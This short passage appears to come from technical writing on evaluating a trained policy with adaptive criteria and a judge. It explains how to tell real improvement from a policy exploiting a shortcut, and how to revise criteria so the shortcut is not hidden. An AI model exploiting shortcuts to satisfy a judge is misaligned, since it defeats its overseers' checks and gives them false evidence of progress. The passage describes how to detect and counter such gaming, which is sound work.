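If the policy has really improved, the evaluator can lower the criterion's difficulty and let the selector move on to harder criteria, while still applying the original one occasionally in case the policy gets worse. If the policy is using a shortcut, lowering the difficulty would hide the problem, because the selector would treat the criterion as settled and seldom apply it. The evaluator should instead rewrite the criterion or change the judge, then calibrate the new version from scratch.
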